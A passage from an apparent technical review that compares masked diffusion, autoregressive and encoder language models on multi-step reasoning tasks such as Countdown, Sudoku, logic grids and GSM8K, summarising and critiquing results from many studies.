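| Autoregressive, from scratch | 303 million | 96.4 | 41.3 | 4.5 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 96.5 | 51.1 | 7.4 |
| Masked diffusion (D3PM) | 85 million | 99.4 | 83.1 | 27.6 |
| MGDM | 6 million | 98.1 | 52.0 | 27.0 |
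| MGDM | 85 million | 99.5 | 91.5 | 46.6 |

MGDM is Ye and colleagues' own version of masked diffusion. It multiplies the loss on each hidden token by

$$\alpha\,(1-p)^{\beta},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. With $\beta = 2$, a token at 10% counts 81 times as much as a token at 90%, so training concentrates on the difficult choices. Without any reweighting, their diffusion model still solved 87.3% of the four-number problems. Most of the lead over the autoregressive model therefore comes from masked diffusion itself.

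The gap was even wider on Sudoku. After training on 100,000 puzzles, a diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved all 1,000 test puzzles, while its autoregressive counterpart solved 20.7% and LLaMA 13B solved 32.9%. On 3-SAT, the diffusion model was slightly ahead on problems with five variables, and its lead grew with seven and nine.

The autoregressive model's mistakes on Countdown fit the explanation that it chooses badly at the start. Asked to make 87 from 16, 4, 40 and 51, it wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, then 11 + 64 = 87. The first two equations are correct, but 11 and 64 can't be combined to make 87, and the third equation is false. On four-number problems, 0.2% of the model's first equations had a calculation error, compared with 7.2% of its second and 48.9% of its third. Ye and colleagues call this the "regretful compromise". The model can evidently do the arithmetic,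 but by the last equation it can't both calculate correctly and reach the target.

Decoding order explains little of the diffusion model's lead over the autoregressive model on four-number problems. The 85-million-parameter diffusion model still solved 75% of them when it wrote its whole answer in a single step. The autoregressive model solved 45.8%, even though it used more sequential computation, with one pass per token. On five-number problems, the diffusion model solved 12.7% in a single step and 46.6% with more steps, while the autoregressive model solved 5.1%.

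### Learning the hard choice from easier ones

If the advantage is already there in a single step, it must come from what the models learn in training. Ye and colleagues attribute it to what they call subgoal imbalance, which means that some tokens in an answer are much harder to learn than the rest. A masked diffusion model is trained to predict a hard token both from the text on its left and with other parts of the answer visible, which sometimes makes the prediction easy. In the Countdown example, the first operation is much easier to predict when the 59 or the 42 is visible.

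To test this, they built a path-finding task in which a second, misleading path crosses the right one. The distance from the crossing to the goal varies, and so does the number of steps the model has to look ahead. Writing the path backwards solved the star graph, but they made this task symmetric so that doing so only moves the difficulty to the other end.

All the models had about 6 million parameters and trained on 50,000 examples. The autoregressive model found the way when it had to look at most one step ahead, but did barely better than guessing when it had to look further. The model that wrote backwards succeeded only in the two opposite cases. The diffusion model was always right.

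Even when both models had only the text on the left, the diffusion model had a lower loss than the autoregressive model on one of the hard choices. Practice on the easier versions had apparently carried over to the hard one, which supports the explanation.

Autoregressive models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same 50,000 examples, still failed on some distances, but a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B solved them all. LLaMA differs from the others in both size and pretraining, so either could explain its success. The small models' failures are therefore limited evidence about the kind of autoregressive model people actually use, such as LLaMA.

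### Choosing the next cell

Kim and colleagues used harder Sudokus than Ye and colleagues, and decoding order made a very large difference on them. They compared a 6-million-parameter diffusion model with two autoregressive models seven times as large. One autoregressive model was trained on grids in the usual order, and the other on examples that listed the cells in the order a solver had filled them.

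| | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, usual order | 9.7% | |
| Autoregressive, solver's order | 87.2% | 32.6% |
| Diffusion, random order | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Diffusion, highest probability first | 18.5% | 9.4% |
| Diffusion, largest margin first | 89.5% | 49.9% |

All three diffusion rows use the same trained weights. The usual form of confidence-based decoding, which picks the cell whose best digit has the highest probability, solved less than a fifth of the puzzles. Picking the cell with the largest gap between its best and second-best digits raised that to almost 90%. Suppose the model gives one cell 50% for a 3 and 48% for a 7, and another cell 45% for a 2 and at most 7% for any other digit. The first rule picks the first cell, even though the 3 and the 7 are almost equally likely. The second rule picks the other cell, because its margin is 38 points instead of 2.

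Both rules solved about 98% of Zebra puzzles, the kind used in ZebraLogic. The autoregressive models solved 80% without the solver's order and 91% with it.

All the Sudoku puzzles used for training could be solved with seven fixed strategies. The harder puzzles required a different strategy or trial and error, so neither model had been trained on puzzles like them. The diffusion model did better than the other model on these, but it still failed on half of them.

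Kim and colleagues' 6-million-parameter model solved 18.5% of their Sudokus with the highest-probability rule, while Ye and colleagues report 100% for a model of that size with the same kind of rule. Kim and colleagues conclude that Ye and colleagues' puzzles must be much easier. That would make the 100% less impressive, but the autoregressive model still solved only a fifth of the same puzzles.

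### Teaching autoregressive models the solver's order

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) introduced training on a solver's order in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*. They kept the ordinary next-token loss and causal attention, and changed only the order of the training text, so that each digit followed from the clues and the digits already written. In the small grid above, this order would start with the 4 in row 3 and reach the first cell two steps later.

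With this change, an autoregressive model solved most Sudokus. When it used beam search, which keeps several partial answers and continues the most probable ones, it did about as well on a standard set of 18,000 puzzles as a neural network designed for Sudoku. Shah and colleagues also found that the model's internal states contained information about which digits were still possible in a cell, so it seems to have learned to track some of the same information as a human solver.

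Next-token prediction can therefore teach a model Sudoku, and the low scores above are due to the order of the text. Kim and colleagues' results support this, since the solver's order raised their autoregressive model's score from 9.7% to 87.2%. The diffusion model's advantage is that it found a good order without help. The autoregressive model needs a solver, which is easy to supply for Sudoku but not for problems that nobody knows how to solve step by step.

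### Computation at positions that are still masked

Order may not be the only difference between the two. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) points out that the predictions a masked diffusion model discards in each pass still help it. While the network works on the first cell of the small grid, its internal state at the start of row 3 can already represent "probably 2", and the network can use that through attention when it predicts the first cell. The paper uses the term "latent tokens" for the gaps that the model predicts but does not yet fill, by analogy with the written steps of a chain of thought.

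When a diffusion model was trained with gaps that could not attend to each other, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku puzzles from the same source as Kim and colleagues', and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles.

They then gave an autoregressive model the same resource. The network receives the text so far, followed by a mask for each remaining token, and learns to predict all the masked tokens at once. Its attention is bidirectional, but it always writes the leftmost missing token. In effect, it trains only on masks that hide the end of a text.

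The first column below is for generating a complete valid grid from scratch, and the Countdown problems use five numbers. The last row, calculated from the scores above it, gives the fraction of the gap that latent tokens closed between the standard autoregressive model and the best diffusion result.

| | Sudoku grids | Sudoku puzzles | Zebra | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 27.4 | 5.5 | 54.7 | 2.6 |
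| Autoregressive with latent tokens | 78.3 | 53.6 | 68.8 | 8.6 |
| Diffusion, random order | 40.5 | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| Diffusion, order by confidence | 86.4 | 80.2 | 96.9 | 27.3 |
| Share of gap closed | 86% | 64% | 33% | 24% |

Latent tokens closed most of the gap on both Sudoku tasks but only a third of it on Zebra and a quarter on Countdown. He and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to the diffusion model's choice of order. The results in the first three columns support this explanation, since the left-to-right model with latent tokens beat diffusion in random order. On those tasks, being free to generate in any order helped only when the model chose the order well.

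Countdown fits this account less well. Even in random order, the diffusion model solved twice as many problems as the left-to-right model with latent tokens. Ye and colleagues' explanation may apply, since the left-to-right model is never trained to make an early choice with later parts of the solution visible.

The training loss at the extra positions was essential. On Sudoku grids with 36 rows and columns, about 1,300 tokens long, the left-to-right model's results improved steadily as it was given more future positions to predict, and with 128 of them it came close to the diffusion model. When the same positions carried no loss, adding more of them made the results worse, so extra space for computation is evidently not enough by itself.

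This is a broader version of the multi-token prediction described earlier, and its gain on Countdown is also small. It stretches the meaning of "autoregressive", because the model generates text from left to right but its loss and attention are closer to masked diffusion's than to GPT-2's. It also loses the training efficiency of causal attention.

### When confidence picks the wrong order

Easiest-first works for Sudoku because a cell about which the model is certain is usually a cell that the clues already determine. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, show that a model can also be certain for a bad reason. Their main example is addition:

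$$4532 + 1469 = 6001.$$

The first digit is 6 and not 5 because the last column produces a carry, which passes through the two middle columns, each of which adds up to 9. Such chains are rare. If the digits are random, the chance that $w$ columns in a row add up to 9 is $10^{-w}$. A model that checks only the next few columns is therefore almost always right and can become very confident, but on a long chain it will write the wrong digit just as confidently.

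Kim and No trained a tiny diffusion model on 20,000 additions of 32-digit numbers, then tested it on 500 sums with chains of at least 28 columns. It got 99.2% right with confidence-based decoding, and all of them right when it had to start with the last digit, as people do on paper. That is a difference of only four sums, but the difference was larger for the untuned LLaDA 8B, which failed on 8.5% of 200 sums with long chains when it chose its own order and on none when it started from the last digit.

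The effect grows when training favours the confident order. They tested PUMA, the faster training procedure from *Stop Training for the Worst*, and accuracy on the longest chains fell to 90.8% with confidence-based decoding, although starting from the last digit still gave 100%. They also tested PAPL, which gives extra weight to tokens the model already finds easy, the opposite of what Ye and colleagues did for Countdown. In PAPL's milder setting, accuracy on those chains fell to about 3% in either order.

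Across other tasks the picture is mixed:

- In mazes with very long corridors, the model trained with ordinary random masks labelled 93% of mazes correctly by confidence, and 100% when it first eliminated dead ends. That order comes from an algorithm that itself solves the maze, so it is useful as a diagnosis but not as a remedy. With somewhat shorter corridors, confidence did better than eliminating dead ends.
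- On four-number Countdown, the order hardly mattered. The model solved 53.0% by confidence, 50.3% in random order and 49.7% when it finished each equation before the next. This fits the earlier sign that diffusion's advantage on Countdown comes largely from training.
- On Sudoku, confidence worked better than random order and better than the orders taken from a solver, and PUMA improved the results.

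Kim and No don't dispute that diffusion models can do well on Sudoku, but their results make Sudoku a poor guide to performance on other tasks. They took their puzzles from a deliberately difficult collection. After training on about 570,000 of them, the ordinary model filled 62.9% of blank cells correctly, and only 35.7% in the hardest 1% of puzzles. These are percentages of cells, and a puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right. The 100% in Ye and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence about Sudoku in general.

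### Solving the same puzzle turned on its side

A person who can solve a Sudoku can also solve it after a quarter turn, because the rules stay the same. *Beyond Raw Competence*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper by Hong, Kim and colleagues, tested whether diffusion models can do this too, using a benchmark that presents the same puzzle in several equivalent layouts. The models solved the standard layout but failed badly on transformed ones.

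Hong and colleagues attribute this to the way a language model reads a grid, as a single line of text. In a nine-by-nine Sudoku, neighbours in a row are one token apart, while neighbours in a column are nine apart. Rotating the grid by a quarter turn swaps these distances. Standard methods of representing position encode how far apart two tokens are in the line, and Hong and colleagues prove that such methods cannot respect the symmetries of a square grid. The network has to learn the row and column rules separately, and it can also learn patterns that depend on the layout.

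Training on the steps of a logical solution greatly improved the models' scores on the standard layout. Results became stable across layouts only when the training data also included rotated and reflected puzzles. A high score on ordinary Sudoku therefore doesn't establish that a model has learned the rules in a general form. The same caution applies to autoregressive models, which represent position similarly, so the finding weakens the claims made for diffusion models without supporting autoregressive ones.

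### Blackboard Intelligence

Most recently, *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that diffusion models can outperform left-to-right ones. It tests full-sized language models on three kinds of problem in which every decision can affect every other: logic grids in the style of ZebraLogic, shift rosters for nurses, and schedules that assign jobs to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible.

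They fine-tuned LLaDA 8B and LLaMA 3.1 8B on the same 30,000 examples of each task, then let LLaDA revise its answers. The method relies on mean confidence, the average over all remaining gaps $M$ of the probability that the model gives to its best guess:

$$C(z) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \max_v\, p_\theta(x_i = v \mid z).$$

Here $z$ is the partly filled grid. One wrong entry tends to make the rest of the grid harder to complete, so the average drops. In the experiments, the average was higher and steadier on puzzles that LLaDA solved.

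For the logic grids and rosters, the procedure is:

1. Fill in the grid one cell at a time by confidence. If mean confidence stays high towards the end, keep the answer.
2. Otherwise start again, and accept a new entry only if it doesn't lower mean confidence.
3. If no entry passes, or if mean confidence is below 90%, try the five likeliest values for a gap, continue each for three steps, and follow the branch with the highest mean confidence.

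These are the results on 500 difficult logic grids:

| | Solved |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 34.6% |
| The same, told which clues its answer violates | 36.6% |
| LLaDA 8B, fine-tuned | 78.4% |
| LLaDA 8B with Blackboard | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to reason step by step | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% |

Blackboard also raised LLaDA's score on rosters from 73.0% to 76.4%, but GPT-5.4 Thinking did better. On schedules, Blackboard raised LLaDA's score from 70.0% to 80.2%, while GPT-5.4 Thinking found the best schedule 77.0% of the time. The procedure for schedules is simpler. If confidence is low, LLaDA writes ten answers and keeps the shortest valid schedule, which an autoregressive model could also do.

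On the logic grids, 44 points of the 56-point gap between LLaMA and Blackboard existed before any revision, so the comparison of the two fine-tuned models matters most. It is well controlled in some respects, with the same examples, similar model sizes and matched settings, and both models solved less than 1% of the grids before fine-tuning. But the models had to output only the finished table, with one token per cell, so LLaMA had to write the first cell without room to work anything out. The same constraint makes Sudoku hard for a left-to-right model. Room to reason can make a large difference, as GPT-5.4's score tripled when it could think at length.

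Jeon and colleagues did not include the obvious control, a LLaMA fine-tuned on deductions written in a solver's order. Shah and colleagues used this kind of training for Sudoku. Jeon and colleagues let LLaMA revise its answers, but it again wrote each revision as a complete table from left to right.

Repeating the training data may also have given LLaDA an advantage, because masked diffusion gains much more from repeated data than next-token prediction does. Both models trained on the logic grids 20 times and the schedules 50 times. The comparison with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is even less controlled, because neither was trained on the task and newer models were available when the paper came out.

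Blackboard's own gain of 12 points on the logic grids is safer evidence, because the weights are the same with and without it. It used 129 passes instead of 35. Kim and No's results suggest a limit, though. If a model assigns high confidence to a wrong entry and to everything that follows from it, mean confidence will not drop, and nothing will trigger a revision.

### From one puzzle to general language models

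Experiments on narrow models are useful for isolating causes. When two networks of the same size train on the same 500,000 Countdown problems and one solves twice as many as the other, differences in data can't explain the gap. These experiments are therefore the clearest evidence that the training objective can affect what a model of realistic size learns about a multi-step problem, even if all the objectives would be equivalent with unlimited data and perfect training.

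These results are much weaker evidence about general models, where the advantage of diffusion largely disappears. In St Sauver's tests, LLaDA and LLaMA 3.1 8B did equally well on Countdown. The two models still seem to have been close after fine-tuning on Countdown, since *LaDiR* (2025), which combines diffusion over internal representations with a language model, reports a first-attempt gain of over 25% relative to a fine-tuned LLaMA 8B and over 20% relative to a fine-tuned LLaDA 8B. Training on general text with a diffusion loss isn't enough to make a model good at constraint puzzles. LLaDA solved few of Zhao and colleagues' small Sudokus before reinforcement learning, and both LLaDA2.0 models did worse on ZebraLogic than the Ling models they came from.

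Autoregressive models can write out their working before they answer, but most of the experiments above did not allow this. Written working does not fully solve the problem for small models. Ye and colleagues cite an autoregressive model trained on written records of a search, including the dead ends. It solved 54.2% of four-number Countdown problems, compared with 45.8% without such records, but was still far below diffusion. With five numbers, a single record can run to 60,000 tokens.

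The kind of working also matters. St Sauver found that plans written in ordinary language made LLaDA worse at Sudoku, because they were either too vague to help or so long that they left too little room for the answer. He concludes that Sudoku doesn't break down into a sequence of steps, but Shah and colleagues' solver produced such a sequence and a left-to-right model learned from it, so the plans are more likely at fault.

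Sudoku, logic grids and rosters also have a fixed layout, which most reasoning lacks. The answer has a known length and each decision has its own place in the grid, so a model can fill in any entry as soon as its value is clear. In a mathematical proof, the number of steps and the place of each one depend on the argument, so a model that hasn't yet worked out the argument can't skip ahead to an easy step in the same way.

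## What encoder models can and cannot reason about

Encoder models such as BERT learn by predicting hidden tokens, as masked diffusion models do, but were not designed to generate text, so they help show how much reasoning a network learns from masked prediction alone. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) names the random masking rate as the main difference between the two kinds of model.

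Researchers usually fine-tune an encoder with a small output layer that picks a label, such as "true" or "false". The network then answers in a single pass, so its layers must perform every deduction within that pass.

### Deductions from rules in plain English

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) tested whether RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, could tell if a statement followed from facts and rules written in simple English. For example, if Bob is big, big people are rough, and rough people are green, then concluding that Bob is green takes two deductions. A program generated new facts and rules at random for each problem, so the model could not answer from general knowledge.

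They trained separate models on questions that needed a limited number of deductions, then tested all of them on questions that needed up to five. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Deductions needed | Trained on up to 1 | Trained on up to 2 | Trained on up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 |
| 4 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 |
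| 5 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 |

The model trained on questions needing up to three deductions generalized to questions needing five, with almost the same accuracy. The models with shallower training scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Most of the deep questions have the answer "true", and these models had probably learned to answer "false" whenever they could not find a short derivation.

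Clark and colleagues also removed one sentence at a time from problems that RoBERTa had answered correctly. When the sentence was irrelevant, the answer stayed the same over 99% of the time. When the proof depended on the sentence, the conclusion no longer followed and the answer should have changed to "false", but it did so only 81% of the time.

Pretraining made the task easier to learn. When Clark and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, which preserved the problems' logic but meant they no longer read as English, accuracy after training fell from 99.3% to 83.3%. The models were also sensitive to wording. The best model scored 66.6% on problems that people had paraphrased more freely, and 98.8% after training on such paraphrases.

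### High scores from statistical cues

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that a near-perfect score on such problems can be misleading. Its problems have the same form but even simpler language, with 5 to 30 properties, up to 120 rules and up to six deductions.

Setting BERT's weights by hand proved that it is large enough for the task. The first layer sorts the text into facts, rules and the question. Each later layer applies every rule whose conditions have already been established and adds the conclusions to the list of facts. A BERT with $n$ layers can therefore solve every problem that needs at most $n-2$ deductions. With the standard 12 layers, the hand-set network solved all problems with up to ten deductions.

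They then trained ordinary BERT models on 560,000 problems from each of two generators. One generator draws facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. The other first decides which statements are true, then draws facts and rules that agree with that choice. Both can produce any problem of this type, but with different frequencies, so a model that had learned the logic would do equally well on both.

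| Training problems | Test problems | 0 deductions | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers first, altered | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

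Training on both kinds of problem did not remove the difficulty. The score at six deductions fell back to almost 50% with a slightly altered generator that produced more alternative proofs for each statement.

Zhang and colleagues blame statistical cues, properties of a problem that are correlated with the answer. One is the number of rules. An extra rule may make a new proof possible and can never undo one, so a statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules. Among the rules-first problems, the answer was "true" for about half of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A model can therefore do well by counting rules without applying them. The cue stops working on problems from the other generator because the correlation is different there.

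The test of this explanation was to balance the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer (for problems with up to 80 rules). Accuracy on answers-first problems with six deductions rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. BERT had therefore been using the number of rules as a cue, but the remaining gap means it was using other cues too.

Removing all the cues is impractical. Suppose a share $p$ of the problems with some property have the answer "true". Balancing them means keeping the false ones and an equal number of true ones, so the generator has to produce

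$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many problems. Among problems with 15 facts, $p$ is about 91%, and $k$ is more than 5. For problems that also have a certain average rule length and exactly 58 rules, $p$ is 99.1% and $k$ is about 56. Each added cue makes the balancing more expensive, and there are far too many cues to list.

These results weaken the case that RoBERTa can reason, because most of Clark and colleagues' test problems came from the same generator as the training problems. Their model did well on some problems written independently, including a well-known puzzle about which birds can fly. But on the largest set of questions about electrical circuits, the model trained on the deepest problems scored 76.7%, while one trained on single deductions scored 97.5%. Clark and colleagues traced most of the errors to a type of question that their generator rarely produced.

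### Whether autoregressive models have the same fault

In both studies, the encoders learned the logic problems from a loss on the true-or-false answer, and masked prediction only supplied the starting weights. An autoregressive model fine-tuned on the same labels could use the same cues, so the failure on new generators doesn't show that masked prediction is bad for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for other networks, although their main experiments use only BERT.

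Autoregressive models fail in similar ways. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports that large language models of the time, like small ones trained on artificial data, did well on problems resembling their training data but much worse when the task, length or format changed. Increasing model size helped only a little. Masked diffusion models can learn shortcuts too, as in Kim and No's addition experiment, where the model assigned high confidence to digits that depended on a long chain of carries.

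The fault therefore occurs with all three objectives. The tests differ, so it is unclear whether the fault is equally severe in each. A model that writes out its deductions also has an advantage over one that only outputs a label, because training can correct each step.

### How DeBERTa writes without retraining

Until 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned encoders on thousands of labelled problems. That year, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a large autoregressive model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) showed that DeBERTa, a 1.5-billion-parameter encoder also released in 2020, can do this too, although many researchers had thought the ability was special to autoregressive models.

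His method leaves the weights unchanged. It adds three mask tokens after the prompt, followed by the marker that ends every text in DeBERTa's training. The model predicts the first mask, the program keeps that token and adds a new mask, and the process repeats. With only one mask, the end marker would come right after it, so the model would tend to predict a full stop. Three masks also suit DeBERTa because it was trained to fill in gaps of up to three tokens.

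DeBERTa thus generates text from left to right, although it was trained to use context from both directions. An older method, which repeatedly masks and resamples tokens anywhere in the text, did much worse. On German-to-English translation, it scored at most 2.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 23.7 for Samuel's method.

For multiple-choice questions, the model scores each possible answer instead of writing one. The simplest score for an encoder hides one token at a time and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens. This goes wrong with long words. DeBERTa splits "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" into nine pieces, each easy to guess from the other eight, so the word gets a higher score than "super". Samuel therefore hides the next two tokens as well:

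$$\text{score}(w) = \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_{<i}, \square, \square, \square, w_{\geq i+3}).$$

On ReCoRD, a reading test in which the model chooses a missing name, this raised accuracy from 80.9% to 87.1%. Scoring strictly from left to right gave 77.2%.

### Where DeBERTa beats GPT-3

Samuel compared DeBERTa with the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, mostly using the prompts OpenAI wrote for GPT-3. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, DeBERTa averaged 65.4 without examples and 69.6 with several, while GPT-3 averaged 55.9 and 60.0. Examples in the prompt improved both models by about four points, so learning from the prompt does not require next-token training.

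GPT-3 was better than DeBERTa at recalling facts and translating. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 32.1% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA, and DeBERTa 17.9%. Samuel suggests that an encoder can often find a missing fact elsewhere in the text during training, so it has less need to store the fact in its weights. He attributes at least part of the weakness in translation to DeBERTa's training text, which was small and almost entirely English.

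Results are more even on the tasks closest to reasoning. In COPA, the model chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event. In WinoGrande, it chooses who or what an ambiguous sentence refers to, and in StoryCloze, the sensible ending of a short story. OpenBookQA tests elementary science.

| | DeBERTa, no examples | GPT-3, no examples | DeBERTa, several examples | GPT-3, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
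| COPA | 78.9 | 77.0 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| WinoGrande | 61.0 | 58.7 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| StoryCloze | 83.6 | 73.4 | 84.8 | 76.1 |
| HellaSwag | 62.0 | 54.7 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| PIQA | 72.9 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 74.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 55.1 | 53.8 | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.6 | 36.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 45.8 | 46.8 | 50.4 | 50.6 |

DeBERTa is clearly better at judging whether a sentence fits its context. The two models perform about equally well on science and physical common sense. None of these tasks requires a chain of intermediate results, so they provide little evidence about reasoning in the sense used here.

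DeBERTa also used about 3.3 times as much compute, but it trained on a far smaller text collection and went through it dozens of times. Its lead could come from the extra compute, the cleaner text or the objective.

### Encoders and autoregressive models trained on the same text

*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) had already compared next-token and masked training under controlled conditions, using several network designs that could all generate text. Immediately after pretraining, models with causal attention trained on next-token prediction did best on new tasks. After fine-tuning on a large mixture of tasks, the best model was an encoder-decoder pretrained with masked prediction. The ranking of objectives can therefore depend on the training that follows.

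*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) makes the closest comparison between encoders and autoregressive models. Its Ettin models come in pairs, one of each type, at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same size and network design and were trained on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens, but they differ in both objective and attention. The encoder's masking rate was 30% for most of training and 15% at the end.

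Encoders did better than autoregressive models at classifying and searching text. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2%, while an autoregressive model with 400 million scored 88.2%. Autoregressive models had the higher average on tasks designed for them, but encoders did better on the tests that amount to classification. At 400 million parameters, for instance, the encoder scored 35.6% on ARC-Challenge and the autoregressive model scored 33.6%.

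Autoregressive models were far ahead on HellaSwag, although DeBERTa had beaten GPT-3 on it. The scoring may explain part of this difference by understating the encoders' ability at such tasks. Weller and colleagues say they used Samuel's left-to-right method for their encoders, and in his ReCoRD test that method lowered the encoder's score by about ten points.

Next, they trained each model further with the other objective, on 50 billion tokens, or about a third of that for the largest models. This did not make up for the original choice. Autoregressive models that had switched to masked prediction still trailed the encoders, and on writing tasks the switched encoders fell further behind as the models got larger. With 1 billion parameters, the results on two harder tests were:

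| | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction throughout | 32.0 | 27.0 |
| Masked prediction, then next-token prediction | 18.9 | 37.0 |

The GSM8K result is the best evidence here that pretraining by masked prediction can weaken multi-step reasoning. The two models are the same size, were trained on the same data, and both generate their answers from left to right. But next-token prediction made up only a small fraction of the switched encoder's training, so the 13-point gap might shrink with a longer next-token phase.

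The switched encoder still solved 18.9%. About 7% of the text in the additional phase was mathematics, so the model may have learned some of its arithmetic there. Measuring how much of its ability came from masked prediction would require training a new model on only that short phase.

### Encoders turned into diffusion models

Researchers can also train an encoder to generate text by masked diffusion while keeping its bidirectional attention. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) showed that this conversion is efficient. In *dLLM*, Zhou, Chen and Tong (2026) converted ModernBERT, a recent encoder, by fine-tuning it on conversations and worked answers with the diffusion loss. They did the same with Qwen3 0.6B, a small autoregressive model, using similar data that included more programming.

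| | GSM8K | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT base, converted | 3.6 | 21.1 | 3.1 |
| ModernBERT large, converted | 9.3 | 25.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.1 | 17.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 22.0 | 18.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, tuned for conversation | 11.3 | 18.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, converted | 29.3 | 26.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, original base model | 59.6 | 41.5 | 32.4 |

The larger ModernBERT, with about 400 million parameters, beats the similarly sized GPT-2 Medium, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was not fine-tuned on worked answers. The ModernBERT model comes close to the chat version of Qwen1.5 on GSM8K and scores higher on BBH. The MATH scores in the first five rows are too low to rank the models.

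The two converted models make a better comparison, because both were trained to generate text with the same diffusion loss. Qwen3 solves three times as many GSM8K problems as the larger version of ModernBERT but scores only slightly higher on BBH. Its starting weights are clearly better for arithmetic, but the gap could come from Qwen3's larger size, its different training text or its next-token pretraining. The scores of the unconverted Qwen models come from their developers, whose test procedures may differ from Zhou and colleagues'.

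*BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (Amador Díaz López, 2026) omits the diffusion loss and has encoders write their answers by confidence-based decoding. Without fine-tuning, BERT scored 11.0% on ARC-Easy and 4.2% on MMLU, mostly because its output matched none of the choices. Ordinary masked training on answers raised these scores to 28.2% and 24.6%, about what guessing would give.

RoBERTa-large reached 44.2% and 33.8% in the same setting. The larger version of BERT, which is similar in size to RoBERTa-large, did only slightly better than the smaller one. BERT and RoBERTa both learned by masked prediction, but RoBERTa trained for longer and on far more text. Having BERT write an explanation before its answer did not improve the answers.

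### Objective, size or missing steps

The lack of written steps does not fully explain the weak results. Zhang and colleagues' BERT failed on problems with six deductions, although its 12 layers are enough for ten. The converted ModernBERT could write out its steps but still solved less than a tenth of GSM8K. Written steps probably help only if the model has learned to produce good ones, and BERT's explanations were evidently not good enough.

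Model size and training data matter a great deal, as RoBERTa's lead over BERT shows, but they can't explain the difference between the two Ettin models on GSM8K, because those models were the same size and trained on the same amount of data. The autoregressive Ettin model solved 32% of the problems, so 1 billion parameters is not too few for problems of this kind. How well a larger encoder would do is an open question. Samuel mentions an XLM-RoBERTa model with 10.7 billion parameters, but it is multilingual and reads at most 512 tokens, and none of these studies tested it on multi-step problems.

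LLaDA learned multi-step arithmetic by predicting hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so that objective doesn't prevent a model from learning it. The low masking rate used to train encoders is still a possible cause of their difficulty with it. At that rate, an encoder rarely has to predict a long passage with no text after it, as a model must when it starts writing a solution. In Amador Díaz López's tests, BERT restored 61.0% of hidden tokens when 15% of a text was hidden, but only 24.4% when 60% was. Text with more gaps is harder for any model, though, so these figures don't show how much a higher masking rate in training would help.

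The Ettin data would allow a direct test. Researchers could train a third model of the same size on the same text with a random masking rate, then use the same diffusion loss to train both it and the encoder to write worked solutions. If the third model did much better than the encoder on GSM8K, the encoder's low masking rate would be the cause. If the two did equally well but stayed behind the autoregressive model, the cause would have to be something both kinds of masked training share.
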